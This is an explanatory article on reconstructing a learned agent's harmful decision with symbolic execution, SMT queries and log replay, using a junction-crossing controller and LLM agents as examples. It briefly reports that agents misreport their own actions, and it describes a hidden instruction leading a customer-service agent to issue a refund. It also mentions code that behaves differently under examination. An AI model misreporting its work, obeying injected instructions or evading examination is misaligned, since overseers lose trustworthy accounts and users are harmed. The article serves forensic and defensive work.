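# Using symbolic execution and formal verification to reconstruct why a learned agent took a harmful action

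## What a formal reconstruction is, and the tools it rests on

A formal reconstruction is an account of a program's decision in which each claim is a theorem about the program's code. After an incident, an investigator translates the part of the program that made the decision into a logical formula, adds the inputs from the log, and uses an automated solver to prove that the code turns those inputs into the recorded action. The investigator can then use the same formula to ask about inputs that never occurred, such as whether a car would still have pulled out if the other driver had not been signalling. The technique comes from software testing, where programmers have used it for decades to find bugs, but its use for assigning responsibility is recent.

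A learned agent is a program that chooses actions using a component fitted to data or to a reward. The component may be a value table, a decision tree, a neural network or a language model. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that lawyers can question a human driver who causes a crash, but not an algorithm. An algorithm is a program, however, and can be translated into logic. One can ask an agent built on a language model what it was doing, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which reruns incidents with such agents in a test environment, disregards their answers on the ground that agents misreport their own actions.

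The investigator instead has the code, the trained component and the trace (the recorded sequence of the program's inputs, internal state and decisions). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for how insurers should deal with AI agents, recommends that investigators collect the inputs (user prompts, tool outputs and environmental data), the tool calls, the branching decisions and the final harmful output. Outsiders seldom get this much. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (the text in which a language model works towards its answer). A formal reconstruction also requires the code, which the owner has to hand over.

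A very small agent is enough to show how the method works. It controls a car waiting to cross a junction while another car approaches. The other car is `d` metres away and moving at `v` metres per second. A programmer wrote the branches below, and training set the numbers 1.5 and 3.

```
if signal == RIGHT:
    if d > 1.5 * v:  move = true
    else:            move = false
else:
    if d > 3 * v:    move = true
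    else:            move = false
```

The two thresholds are gaps in seconds, because a distance divided by a speed is a time. The controller requires a gap of 1.5 seconds if the other car is signalling that it will turn off, and three seconds if it is not. Suppose a crash log shows a right signal, d = 20 and v = 10. The controller moved the car off, the other driver went straight on, and the cars collided.

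### Five questions in one word

"Why did the car move?" can be a request for at least five different things, and they need different evidence.

1. Mechanism: which code path and which inputs produced the action? The controller saw a right signal and compared 20 with 15.
2. Difference: what change would have altered the action? No signal would have done it, or a distance of 15 metres or less.
3. Cause of harm: which earlier event or component led to the crash? Perhaps the other driver forgot to cancel the indicator, or perhaps a camera misread it.
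4. Purpose: what was the behaviour directed at? A car that moves on a short gap may be relying on the signal as most drivers do, or it may be indifferent to crashes.
5. Training: why did the training process produce a threshold of 1.5 and not, say, 2.5?

A log records what reached the agent but not what its decision depended on, so it doesn't establish the mechanism. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the agent had read a tool output that showed the hazard (such as a list of zero-byte placeholder files) before it did the damage. An investigator who found that output in the transcript and inferred that the agent had acted on it would have been wrong. With code, an investigator can follow the input through the program to see whether any branch depends on it.

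Difference is the easiest of the five for the toy controller, but it can be hard to pin down because there are so many differences to choose from. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the accountability of autonomous systems, separates what the agent could have done differently from what it would have done in a different situation, two questions that people run together in ordinary speech. An analyst can answer the second from the code alone. The first compares the agent's policy with other policies it might have had, and whether another action would have turned out better depends on how the world responds.

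Because of that dependence on the world, the code alone also cannot show what caused the harm. The controller's formula ends at `move = true` and includes no other driver and no collision. To get from the decision to the crash, an investigator needs either a description of how the surroundings behave or a way to rerun the episode. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* reruns the episode and counts an element of the environment as a cause only if changing that element alone lowers the harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well one can diagnose failed agent runs, changes an action instead. It restores the environment to the moment before one chosen step, substitutes another action there, and lets the agent continue on its own. A diagnosis is scored by the share of replays in which the agent then completes its task. These two tests can produce different results. For example, hard braking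 a second before impact might have saved both cars, even though the trouble began with an indicator left on.

Purpose matters because legal judgments can depend on it. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes as saying that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". In their example, a junction crash much like the one above, the same act fits a careful car, an impatient one and one built to cause crashes. They leave open whether a program can have intentions, and propose to establish whether its behaviour across many situations is consistent with a given purpose. A court does roughly the same with a human defendant, whose thoughts it cannot replay either. An answer about purpose is therefore inferred from many answers about difference, and it is no stronger than the choice of situations behind it.

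The finished program contains almost no information about training. The 1.5 may come from a reward for speed, a simulator in which every car that signals right does turn right, or a typing error in a settings file, and the number would look the same in each case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes training, development and design choices among the factors that predispose an agent to incidents. To learn about them, an investigator has to examine the reward function, the data and the development records.

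### Running a program on unknowns

Symbolic execution is the basic tool for mechanism and difference. It means running a program on symbols for unknown values instead of concrete ones, and collecting the conditions under which the program takes each path. The standard early account is King's *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976). King wanted a method between testing a program on a few samples and proving it correct. His simplest example is a procedure that adds three numbers. Given 1, 3 and 5, it returns 9, but given three symbols, it returns their sum as an expression that holds for every triple of integers.

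Alongside the values of the variables, the symbolic run keeps a formula that records the assumptions made about the inputs so far. King called this formula the path condition; it is also called the path constraint. It starts as "true". When the run reaches an `if`, it checks whether the path constraint already determines the test's result. If so, the run continues along the only possible branch. If not, it splits in two, and one copy adds the test to its path constraint while the other adds the test's negation.

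On the junction controller, the run reaches `signal == RIGHT` knowing nothing about the signal, so it splits. Each copy then meets a comparison between `d` and a multiple of `v`, knows nothing about those either, and splits again. That leaves four paths:

| Path | Path constraint | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | signal is right, and d > 1.5v | move |
| B | signal is right, and d ≤ 1.5v | wait |
| C | signal is not right, and d > 3v | move |
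| D | signal is not right, and d ≤ 3v | wait |

The logged inputs satisfy the constraint of path A and of no other, and with that the question of mechanism has its answer.

Only one row fits because, as King showed, the constraints of any two completed paths exclude each other. Where the paths split, one takes on a condition and the other takes on its negation. King also showed that each completed path has at least one real input that follows it. Running the program on numbers gives the same result as running it on symbols and then substituting the numbers. Because of this last property, an investigator can treat the table as a description of the program itself.

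King noted that all of this holds for an idealised language with integers of unlimited size and a perfect theorem prover. In real programs, a loop whose length depends on the input gives an infinite tree of paths, and even a finite tree can be enormous. A prover may also fail to detect that a branch is impossible, so the symbolic run follows a path that no real execution could take. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008), in *KLEE*, describe the tool that made symbolic execution practical for ordinary systems software. They ran it on 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in Coreutils, the basic utilities of many Unix systems, for more than 15 years. On the Coreutils programs, with memory capped at one gigabyte, the peak number of paths that KLEE held open at once averaged 51,385 per program. They also name what the field calls the environment problem, which is that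 code reads files, waits for the network and responds to users, and somebody has to decide what the symbolic run should assume about these interactions.

An investigator has an advantage here because most of the inputs in an incident are already fixed. King's binary search example shows how much this helps. The execution tree is infinite when the array can be any length, but it has eleven leaves when the search is confined to five elements.

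The controller is also an easy case because its learned part consists of two constants, which go into the path constraints unchanged. This assumes only that the car was using those constants at the time. A neural network would add a great deal of arithmetic instead of two numbers, which affects whether a solver can solve the constraints.

### Asking a solver

An investigator can read four paths off a table by eye but not four thousand, so the investigator passes the path constraints to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. This is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bit strings and similar objects can be made true. The theories are the rules for those objects. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, the formula is satisfiable, and the assignment is called a model of the formula. This sense of "model" is unrelated to a trained model.

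Take the crash again and ask: with the other car at the same distance and the same speed, might the controller have waited? In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the operator comes before its arguments, and the question looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(set-option :produce-models true)
(declare-const right Bool)
(declare-const d Real)
(declare-const v Real)
(declare-const move Bool)

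(assert (or
  (and right       (> d (* 1.5 v))  move)
  (and right       (<= d (* 1.5 v)) (not move))
  (and (not right) (> d (* 3.0 v))  move)
  (and (not right) (<= d (* 3.0 v)) (not move))))

(assert (= d 20.0))
(assert (= v 10.0))
(assert (not move))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The long assertion is the table of paths, one row to a line. The next two hold the distance and speed at their logged values. The last one demands that the car wait. Nothing constrains the signal, so the solver is free to choose it, and it returns:

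```
sat
(
(define-fun right () Bool false)
(define-fun d () Real 20.0)
(define-fun v () Real 10.0)
(define-fun move () Bool false)
)
```

The only assignment that satisfies the formula is the one in which the other car does not signal right, so the investigator has learned that at this distance and speed the decision depended entirely on the signal. The investigator can check this assignment without trusting the solver by running the real controller on it and seeing whether the car stays put. Cadar and colleagues generate their bug reports in the same way. They solve a path constraint for concrete inputs and run the unmodified program on them, and the program will follow the same path provided it is deterministic.

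This was a might-query. It asks whether the agent would have acted in a given way in at least one scenario of some set, so a single example settles it. A would-query asks about every scenario in the set, so checking examples is not enough to prove it. For example, an investigator might ask whether the controller would have waited with no right signal and the other car doing 10 metres per second anywhere between 15 and 25 metres away. There are infinitely many distances in that range, so the investigator cannot check them one by one. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains for beginners how to prove such a claim by asserting its opposite. Here the investigator asserts the scenario and that the car *moves*. With no right signal and the other car at that speed, the controller needs more than 30 metres to move, so the assertions contradict each other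 and the solver returns `unsat`. This proves that the car waits in every one of these scenarios.

A formula is valid if it is true under every assignment, or equivalently if its negation is unsatisfiable. The same procedure can therefore check both satisfiability and validity, and the solver has just used it to show that "if the scenario is one of these, the car waits" is valid. If we extend the range to 35 metres, the proof fails, and the solver returns `sat` with a counterexample, such as the car being at 32 metres and moving off.

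An exercise from Barrett and colleagues shows how far this goes beyond testing. It asks whether multiplying an even 32-bit integer by another 32-bit integer can ever give 1 in machine arithmetic. The answer is `unsat`, which rules out all 2^63 pairs of numbers, or about nine billion billion. Machine arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic, however, and the script above treats `d` and `v` as ideal real numbers. Close to a threshold, rounding in the car's computer could lead to a different decision from the one the ideal formula gives. Judson and colleagues therefore encode floating-point numbers and bit strings as the machine handles them, which takes more computing time.

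In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis held that "if it had been so, this would have happened" is true, roughly, when the consequence holds in all the possible worlds that satisfy the "if" and otherwise differ least from ours. "Might" requires it only in some of them. Applying this to a program is difficult because someone must decide which imagined states differ least from the real one. Judson and colleagues considered a numerical bound on the difference, but judged that a measure able to capture the nuances of large programs and social settings would be extremely hard to define, and left the choice of scenarios to the investigator. This seems right to us as a practical matter, but it means that a proved "would" is relative to the range of scenarios the investigator chose.

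### Proof before deployment and questions after an incident

Formal verification means proving that every execution allowed by stated assumptions has a stated property. King saw that if a program's tree of symbolic execution paths is finite and somebody has written down what counts as correct, exploring the whole tree is the same process as proving the program correct. One could therefore verify the controller before it drives instead of waiting for a crash.

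Judson and colleagues agree that this would be ideal but give reasons why it often will not happen. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every program, and even where a proof is possible in theory, it may take too much computation. I think their other reason is more fundamental, and the toy controller illustrates it. If the engineers had tried to prove the property "never move on a gap of three seconds or less", the solver would have immediately found a counterexample in which the other car is signalling right. That may not be a defect, since drivers commonly pull out when an approaching car signals that it will turn off. Before anyone can call the program correct or incorrect, somebody has to decide how far a car may rely on another driver's signal, which is a question of law and policy on which people disagree.

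An investigator can ask what the car would do in a given scenario without first defining good driving. This kind of question, a would-query, needs only a scenario, which can be specific inputs or a range of them, and a behaviour, such as "the car waits". It is a small verification problem, using the same mathematics as any other, with the scenario as its assumption and the behaviour as its property. The solver proves or refutes the claim, and the investigator adds the result to the established facts and chooses the next question. A human judges fault at the end.

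Programmers looking for bugs have long been in a similar position. *Formula-Based Software Debugging* explains that they rarely have a detailed specification and work from a failed test. One method it describes combines the test's input, the program and the expected output into a single formula. Because the test failed, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver looks for the smallest part of the program whose removal would make it satisfiable. We can try this on the crash, with "wait" as the expected output. The car would wait at 20 metres if we raised the 1.5 to 2 or more, or if we deleted the special treatment of a right signal. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these repairs, although the first places the fault in a number that came out of training and the second in a line that a programmer wrote. The investigator also has to supply the expected output, so even this method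 needs a little more than a scenario and a behaviour.

A proof before deployment, if one can be obtained, covers every case its assumptions allow. An analysis after an incident is narrower because it answers only the questions somebody thought to ask. An investigator who never varies the signal will not discover that it mattered, even if every theorem they prove is true.

Judson and colleagues claim that their method has an advantage over human testimony because a human can lie and "the car cannot". This is true in the sense that a valid formula holds regardless of what anyone wants. But the theorems concern only the code and inputs that went into the formula. If someone edits the log or supplies an older version of the software, the solver can still confirm a false account of the incident. The method assumes that the program and the trace are the ones from the incident.

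## Securing the evidence and confirming that the replay matches the incident

An investigator has to show that the code and the log reproduce what an agent did before asking what it would have done in other circumstances. Judson and colleagues call this test a factual query. It holds every input at its logged value and checks whether the program makes the logged decision. The junction controller passes, since the inputs from the crash fit path A. A real agent can fail the test for reasons unrelated to the crash, for instance because nobody saved something the decision depended on.

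### What to preserve

For a machine such as a car, the investigator needs at least the following.

| Evidence | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Source code and the compiled program | People analyse the source, but the machine ran the compiled version |
| Trained weights, thresholds and settings files | Changing the controller's 1.5 to 2.5 reverses its decision |
| Library versions, compiler options and hardware model | They affect how the arithmetic rounds |
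| Inputs as the agent received them | The decision code responds to these, whatever was really on the road |
| Internal state | Earlier readings can affect a later decision |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | An agent that draws random numbers will otherwise draw different ones |

Judson and colleagues use logs that record the world as the agent perceived it, so the crash logs contain "signal is right" rather than an image of the indicator. These logs are enough to replay the decision code. To find out whether the agent misread the indicator, the investigator also needs the camera images and the software that interpreted them.

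An agent built on a language model has more parts to save. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a 2026 protocol for rerunning agents that use tools, lists the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser that reads the model's output, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. It also lists both the sampling settings the agent requested and those actually sent to the provider. The weights are harder to save because they are often held by a company that rents out access to the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a technical description of a recorder for agent runs, points out that weights and routing can change without notice. A model's name in a log therefore doesn't identify the exact model that answered.

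*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts dependencies by whether and how they can be replayed. Some are pure computation, which anyone can repeat. Others, such as a web page the agent read, can be replayed only from a saved copy. A replay can't cover a dependency that varies from run to run if nobody captured it.

### Choosing the moment

The investigator then has to pick the critical moment from the log, and software gives little help with this. The tool *soid* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) has a slider that steps through the log and shows the agent's inputs at each time step, but the investigator has to choose the step using their own knowledge of driving. In the paper's simulated crash, it is the step at which the car releases its brakes and enters the junction, because the car had no decisions left to make by the time of the impact.

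The entry that records the harmful act may also come after the step where the agent decided on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and then calls the refund tool. The tool call is the visible harm, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

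Sometimes the agent causes harm by failing to make a decision, so no single entry stands out. Judson and colleagues allow for this with a "window of agency", the period in which the agent either decided something or failed to decide while the harm played out. But their queries keep the sensor readings fixed from the chosen moment onwards. If a car received fresh readings many times a second and never braked, an investigator would need a separate query for each round of readings.

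### What a successful replay proves

A factual query fixes every input, so only one path through the program remains, and the result is the same as running the program normally. Judson and colleagues still pose the query in logic because the investigator can then state conditions on internal variables as well as on the final output, and because the result belongs to the same chain of proof as the later questions. The query also separates a decision from a mechanical failure by confirming that the car's program made it move and that it did not, say, roll forward on faulty brakes. In their simulated crash, each factual query took about 4.2 seconds, most of it spent on symbolic execution and about four thousandths of a second on solving.

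Passing this check does not prove that the owner supplied the controller involved in the crash. The crash happened at a gap of two seconds, and any controller with a right-signal threshold below 2 would have moved. If the owner supplied a version with a threshold of 1.9 instead of 1.5, the factual query would still succeed, but any later answer about shorter gaps could be wrong.

Replaying the whole log, not just the critical moment, can put tighter bounds on the threshold. Suppose that earlier in the day the car waited for a signalling driver at a gap of 1.4 seconds. The threshold must then be at least 1.4 seconds, and combined with the evidence from the crash, this limits it to the range from 1.4 up to 2 seconds. Each further decision in the log can narrow that range.

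### When the replay disagrees with the log

Suppose the log records `move` but the replay gives `wait`. The easiest check is to run the replay several times. If identical inputs lead to different decisions, the program depends on randomness or timing that the log didn't capture. If every run gives the same decisions but they differ from the log, the fault lies in the program version, the inputs, the hardware or the log itself. The pattern of mismatches across the whole log helps to distinguish these causes.

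Replaying the log on the wrong version tends to produce systematic mismatches. If the car ran with a threshold of 1.2 seconds and the investigator has the version with 1.5, the two will disagree at every signalled gap above 1.2 and up to 1.5 seconds, and agree everywhere else. The investigator should then be able to find a version that matches throughout by replaying the log on other archived versions.

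If two log entries have the same recorded inputs but different decisions, the log is missing an input, because a deterministic program given only those inputs would have made the same decision both times. If the investigator suspects a particular input, such as the output of a pedestrian detector that wasn't logged, they can treat it as unknown and use the solver to check whether any value of it leads to the logged decision. If none does, that input can't explain the mismatch on its own.

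Hardware faults are more likely to be isolated. A corrupted bit in memory might produce one decision that no archived version can reproduce, while the entries on either side replay correctly. Investigators infer such a fault by ruling out other causes, so they need supporting evidence, such as the computer's record of memory errors. A clumsy forgery looks much the same, because editing a single entry also leaves a single mismatch. A careful forger would edit the inputs along with the decision, and the replay would then succeed.

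### Whether the code and the log are genuine

Judson and colleagues suggest using accountable logging and verifiable computation to support the assumption that the logs and the agent's code are genuine. Signed builds can also support it.

In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. The owner could still recompute the whole chain, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest hash, or a chip outside the owner's control has to sign the entries. Such a log can show that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but it will also preserve any false reading that a component wrote.

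The developer can sign a hash of each release of the program, and the car can log the hash of whatever it loads at start-up. The investigator compiles the disclosed source with the recorded compiler and options, then compares the hash of the result with the logged one. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source compiled under the same conditions always gives a bit-for-bit identical file.

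The strongest method is verifiable computation, in which the machine produces a mathematical proof that a given program turned given inputs into a given output. A zero-knowledge proof also lets the owner keep the program or the inputs secret. This is currently too slow to be practical for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens (word fragments, each of which needs its own pass) would take about 41 days.

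Even genuine code can behave differently under examination. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A driving agent could contain a similar branch that raises the threshold from 1.5 to 3 whenever a diagnostic cable is connected.

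Ordinary workbench testing would miss this branch because the cable would always be connected. Symbolic execution can expose it if the investigator treats the cable's state as unknown. But if the owner removes the branch before handing over the code, the analysis can't find it, and only something like a logged hash would reveal the substitution.

### Neural networks that do not repeat exactly

Judson and colleagues also assume that the program is deterministic. In practice, a neural network often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round after each arithmetic operation and the order of additions, which can change between runs, affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that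 to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains how a server that batches requests from many users can produce different results for the same input. When the graphics chip has one row of numbers to add up, it splits the row between two processors and computes (a+b)+(c+d). When it has four rows, it gives each processor whole rows and computes a+b+c+d from left to right. The two orders can round differently, so the last digits of one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. This is usually harmless, but a language model reads back each token it writes, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

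Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through one model produced 80 different outputs, although the model was set to choose its most probable token every time. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company attributes this mainly to the changing load on the server and adds that other kinds of chip are affected too. Other customers' traffic is therefore a missing input in the sense used above, because the decision depended on it and no log of the agent contains it.

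The problem is smaller for a network that runs alone on a car's own computer. Shah found that a local model that handles one request at a time replays exactly with a fixed seed. For shared servers, engineers have written batch-invariant routines, which always add in the same order but are slow. Zhao and colleagues measured one step of generation at 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Their own system takes 32.6 milliseconds. It pads every batch to the same size during generation, so that the standard routines always add in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed repeatable output slowed down the ten others in its batch and cut total throughput by 56 per cent. An operator has little reason to accept this slowdown every day for the sake of a possible investigation.

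Relying on a setting called "deterministic" is also risky. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) counted how often two runs of a model gave the possible next tokens raw scores that were identical in every bit. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, each in two configurations. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison, but on Gemma3-4B, all four showed mismatches in every category of test.

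During the incident the model wrote its answer token by token, but an investigator can check the transcript much faster by feeding it in all at once. The two procedures perform the same mathematics, yet in one SGLang configuration only 3 of 384 comparisons between them agreed exactly. Many of these differences are probably too small to change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues built an inference program that matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they used formal verification to prove that scheduling and caching cannot alter its scores. The program runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and the guarantee holds only for a fixed model and a fixed configuration of hardware and software. It is therefore worth preserving the hardware model even when the software is deterministic.

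An easier approach is to record the model's answers and play them back. *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper on the recorder mentioned above, claims determinism only for replays that use stored responses, not for running the model again. The model's answer then becomes another logged input, and the factual query can prove that the surrounding code turned it into the harmful action, but not that the model would give that answer to that prompt. If the investigator changes something and the agent sends a prompt that wasn't in the original run, there is no stored answer to use, and someone has to sample the model again to learn what it might have answered.

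Where exact repetition is out of reach, the method of Karvonen and colleagues can at least distinguish rounding from something worse. A common way to pick the next token is to take the model's score for each candidate, add random noise scaled by a setting called the temperature, and choose the highest total:

z = score + temperature × noise

An investigator who knows the seed can regenerate exactly the same noise, so with the right model and settings, only rounding can make the totals differ. The investigator computes the totals with a trusted copy of the model and subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The difference is zero if the recorded token has the highest total, and small if rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens came out highest. It tends to be large if the provider used another model, seed or temperature.

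In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Averaged over 300 tokens, the measure almost perfectly identified a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits. It was less reliable at detecting a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the two sides used different graphics chips. The researchers warn that one token usually carries too little information for a verdict, which is a problem when the incident depends on a single token. Even so, a near-tie at that token would be an important finding, because it would mean the agent might have acted differently if the server had been busier.

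### The Tempe investigation

Investigators can learn a lot from a good log without any theorem proving, as the best-known official investigation of a driverless car shows. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to a passage from the report in Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

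Uber's self-driving system changed its classification of the woman several times, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. *Blind Spot*, a short account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the system reset its tracking each time and so did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, it planned to swerve around an object it had classified as stationary. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually.

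Two rows of the table above are critical to replaying this case. Replaying the last sensor reading without the tracking history would have given the program a different input from the one it received, and anyone who didn't know that emergency braking was switched off would have predicted the wrong action. Uber also told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. That claim concerned a different program, and checking it independently would require the new software and the original sensor recordings.

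### Who can demand the logs and the code

Safety boards can get such material from a company, but other investigators depend on more general laws. In the EU, the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically once its rules for those systems apply. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if somebody died. Before informing the authorities, they must not alter the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. A market surveillance authority can obtain the source code, but only by a reasoned request and after testing and documents prove insufficient. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval.

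Insurers could demand evidence by contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises them to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would also cover agents that no law classifies as high-risk.

EU Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which treats software as a product and which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, will give injured people their own way to obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so a car sold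 in 2025 stays under the old ones. The directive does not require the evidence to be in a runnable form, so a claimant who wants to replay the incident should ask for the compiled program, the weights, the settings and the logged inputs by name.

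## Turning the agent's code into a formula and questioning it

Once the replay agrees with the log, the investigator can start changing the inputs. Judson and colleagues designed soid for this stage, to answer would-queries (about every scenario in a set) and might-queries (about at least one). It relies mainly on two existing programs. KLEE-Float, a version of KLEE that supports floating-point arithmetic, finds the paths through the code, and the SMT solver Z3 tests the resulting formula. Soid is available online, so both sides in a dispute can run the same queries if both have the agent's code.

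In a second crash at the junction, another car with the same controller logged a right signal, d = 12 and v = 5, and moved off. At this speed, the controller requires more than 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 metres with a right signal and more than 3 × 5 = 15 metres with no signal. The program is short enough to work this out without a solver, so the method's answers are easy to check by hand.

### Describing a scenario

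Judson and colleagues divide a program's variables into three groups. Environment inputs come from outside the agent, like `signal`, `d` and `v`. Internal state is whatever the agent carries over from earlier steps. The junction controller has none, but a controller that averaged its last few distance readings would store the older readings as internal state. Decision variables hold what the agent decides, here just `move`. The trained thresholds are in none of these groups because they are constants in the program, so a question about a threshold of 2.5 would be about a different controller.

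To build a scenario, the investigator starts from the logged inputs and loosens some of them. For the second crash, they might remove the signal, keep the speed at 5 and let the distance be anything from 10 to 20 metres. In soid, the investigator writes the scenario as a handful of Python functions, described in Judson and colleagues' paper on the tool. The right-hand column shows what each function would contain for the question "would the car always have moved?"

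| Function | What it contains | Second crash |
|---|---|---|
| `declare` | The variables in each group and their types | `signal`, `d`, `v`; no internal state; `move` |
| `environmental` | Conditions on the environment inputs | No signal, v = 5, d from 10 to 20 |
| `state` | Conditions on the internal state | None |
| `falsified` (optional) | The logged inputs, which soid will exclude | Right signal, d = 12, v = 5 |
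| `behavior` | The behaviour in question | `move` is true |

The investigator has to know what these variables mean but not how the code uses them. Judson and colleagues wanted lawyers and regulators to be able to ask questions without studying the agent's internals.

Judson and colleagues' technical report limits each condition in a scenario to one variable. An investigator can set a range for distance and a range for speed, but cannot ask about all gaps between two and three seconds, because a gap in seconds depends on both. The restriction is meant to keep the questions simple. The proofs do not depend on it, and the conference version of the paper drops it.

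Conditions that treat each variable separately can also allow combinations that could never occur on a road. For example, a controller might store the previous and current distance readings, taken a tenth of a second apart. If the investigator lets both range from 10 to 20 metres, the scenario includes cases where the other car jumps backwards ten metres between readings. The solver may then return such a jump as a counterexample to a claim about the controller. The counterexample would correctly describe the program but have no bearing on how the car drives.

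The same problem can arise when an investigator changes only one value. Judson and colleagues require an imagined scenario to share the real history up to the critical moment, so that nobody has to work out how the world would have developed from an earlier change. But at the critical moment, the investigator can set the inputs to anything, including values that could not be reached from the step before. If the investigator moves the other car from 12 metres to 16 but leaves a stored reading of 12.5 in place, a controller that rejects implausible jumps might discard the new distance. The car would then wait because of the jump rather than the gap. To test the effect of the gap, the investigator has to change the stored reading too.

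### Building the decision logic

When symbolic execution starts with nothing known about the inputs, the controller has four paths. For soid, KLEE-Float starts with the scenario as its initial path constraint, which removes some of them. With no signal, the test `signal == RIGHT` can only be false, so the run does not split there. The speed is 5, so the next test becomes `d > 15`. The distance could be on either side of 15, and the run splits once. Two paths remain, and joining them with "or" gives the formula that Judson and colleagues call the decision logic and write as Π:

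```
Π =  (no signal, v = 5, 10 ≤ d ≤ 20, d > 15, move is true)
  or (no signal, v = 5, 10 ≤ d ≤ 20, d ≤ 15, move is false)
```

Each line combines a path constraint with the value that the path gives to `move`. A real driving program computes many other values, but Π includes only the variables that the behaviour mentions and whatever their values depend on.

A path constraint is a condition on the program's inputs and does not normally include its results. To include the decision, Judson and colleagues introduce a new unknown just after the program computes `move` and have KLEE-Float assume that it equals `move`. KLEE-Float adds this assumption to the path constraint like any other condition, so the resulting formula includes the decision.

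soid builds a new Π for every query. Judson and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to calculate one large formula for all possible executions and reuse it. That would save repeated symbolic execution, but the solver would have to deal with a much bigger formula each time. Their approach suits an investigation in which most inputs are fixed and each question covers a small set of circumstances.

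The formula uses the machine's own numbers, which are finite in number, so a solver can in principle settle every query, though it may take too long. These numbers include values that few people would think to ask about, such as NaN ("not a number"), which a failed sensor might deliver. In C, the test `d > 15` is false if `d` is NaN, so the junction controller would wait. If the programmer had instead told the car to wait if `d <= 15` and otherwise to move, the controller would behave the same on ordinary numbers but would drive into the junction when `d` is NaN. If the investigator leaves `d` unrestricted, the solver can find this case without anyone having thought of it.

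### What the solver has to prove

Let φ stand for the scenario, F for the logged inputs and β for the behaviour. Judson and colleagues prove that each type of query can be answered by testing one formula, in which ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

| Query | The answer is yes exactly when |
|---|---|
| Factual: did the agent do β? | (φ ∧ Π) → β is valid |
| Would: would it have done β in every scenario of the set? | (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is valid |
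| Might: would it have done β in at least one scenario of the set? | φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β is satisfiable |

In a factual query, φ fixes every input at its logged value. In the other two queries, φ is the loosened scenario and ¬F removes the real event from it. The paper gives the might-query in a longer but logically equivalent form.

The proof for would-queries considers every assignment of values to the variables. If the inputs fall outside the scenario or match the log, φ ∧ ¬F is false. If the inputs fit but `move` has a value that the program would not compute from them, Π is false. In both cases the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true. The remaining assignments are real executions within the scenario, and for these the implication is true exactly when the agent does β. The formula is therefore valid if and only if the agent does β in all of them. None of the formulas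 needs an explicit "for every" or "there exists", because testing validity checks whether a formula is true for every assignment, and testing satisfiability checks whether it is true for at least one. Solvers are generally much better at formulas without such quantifiers.

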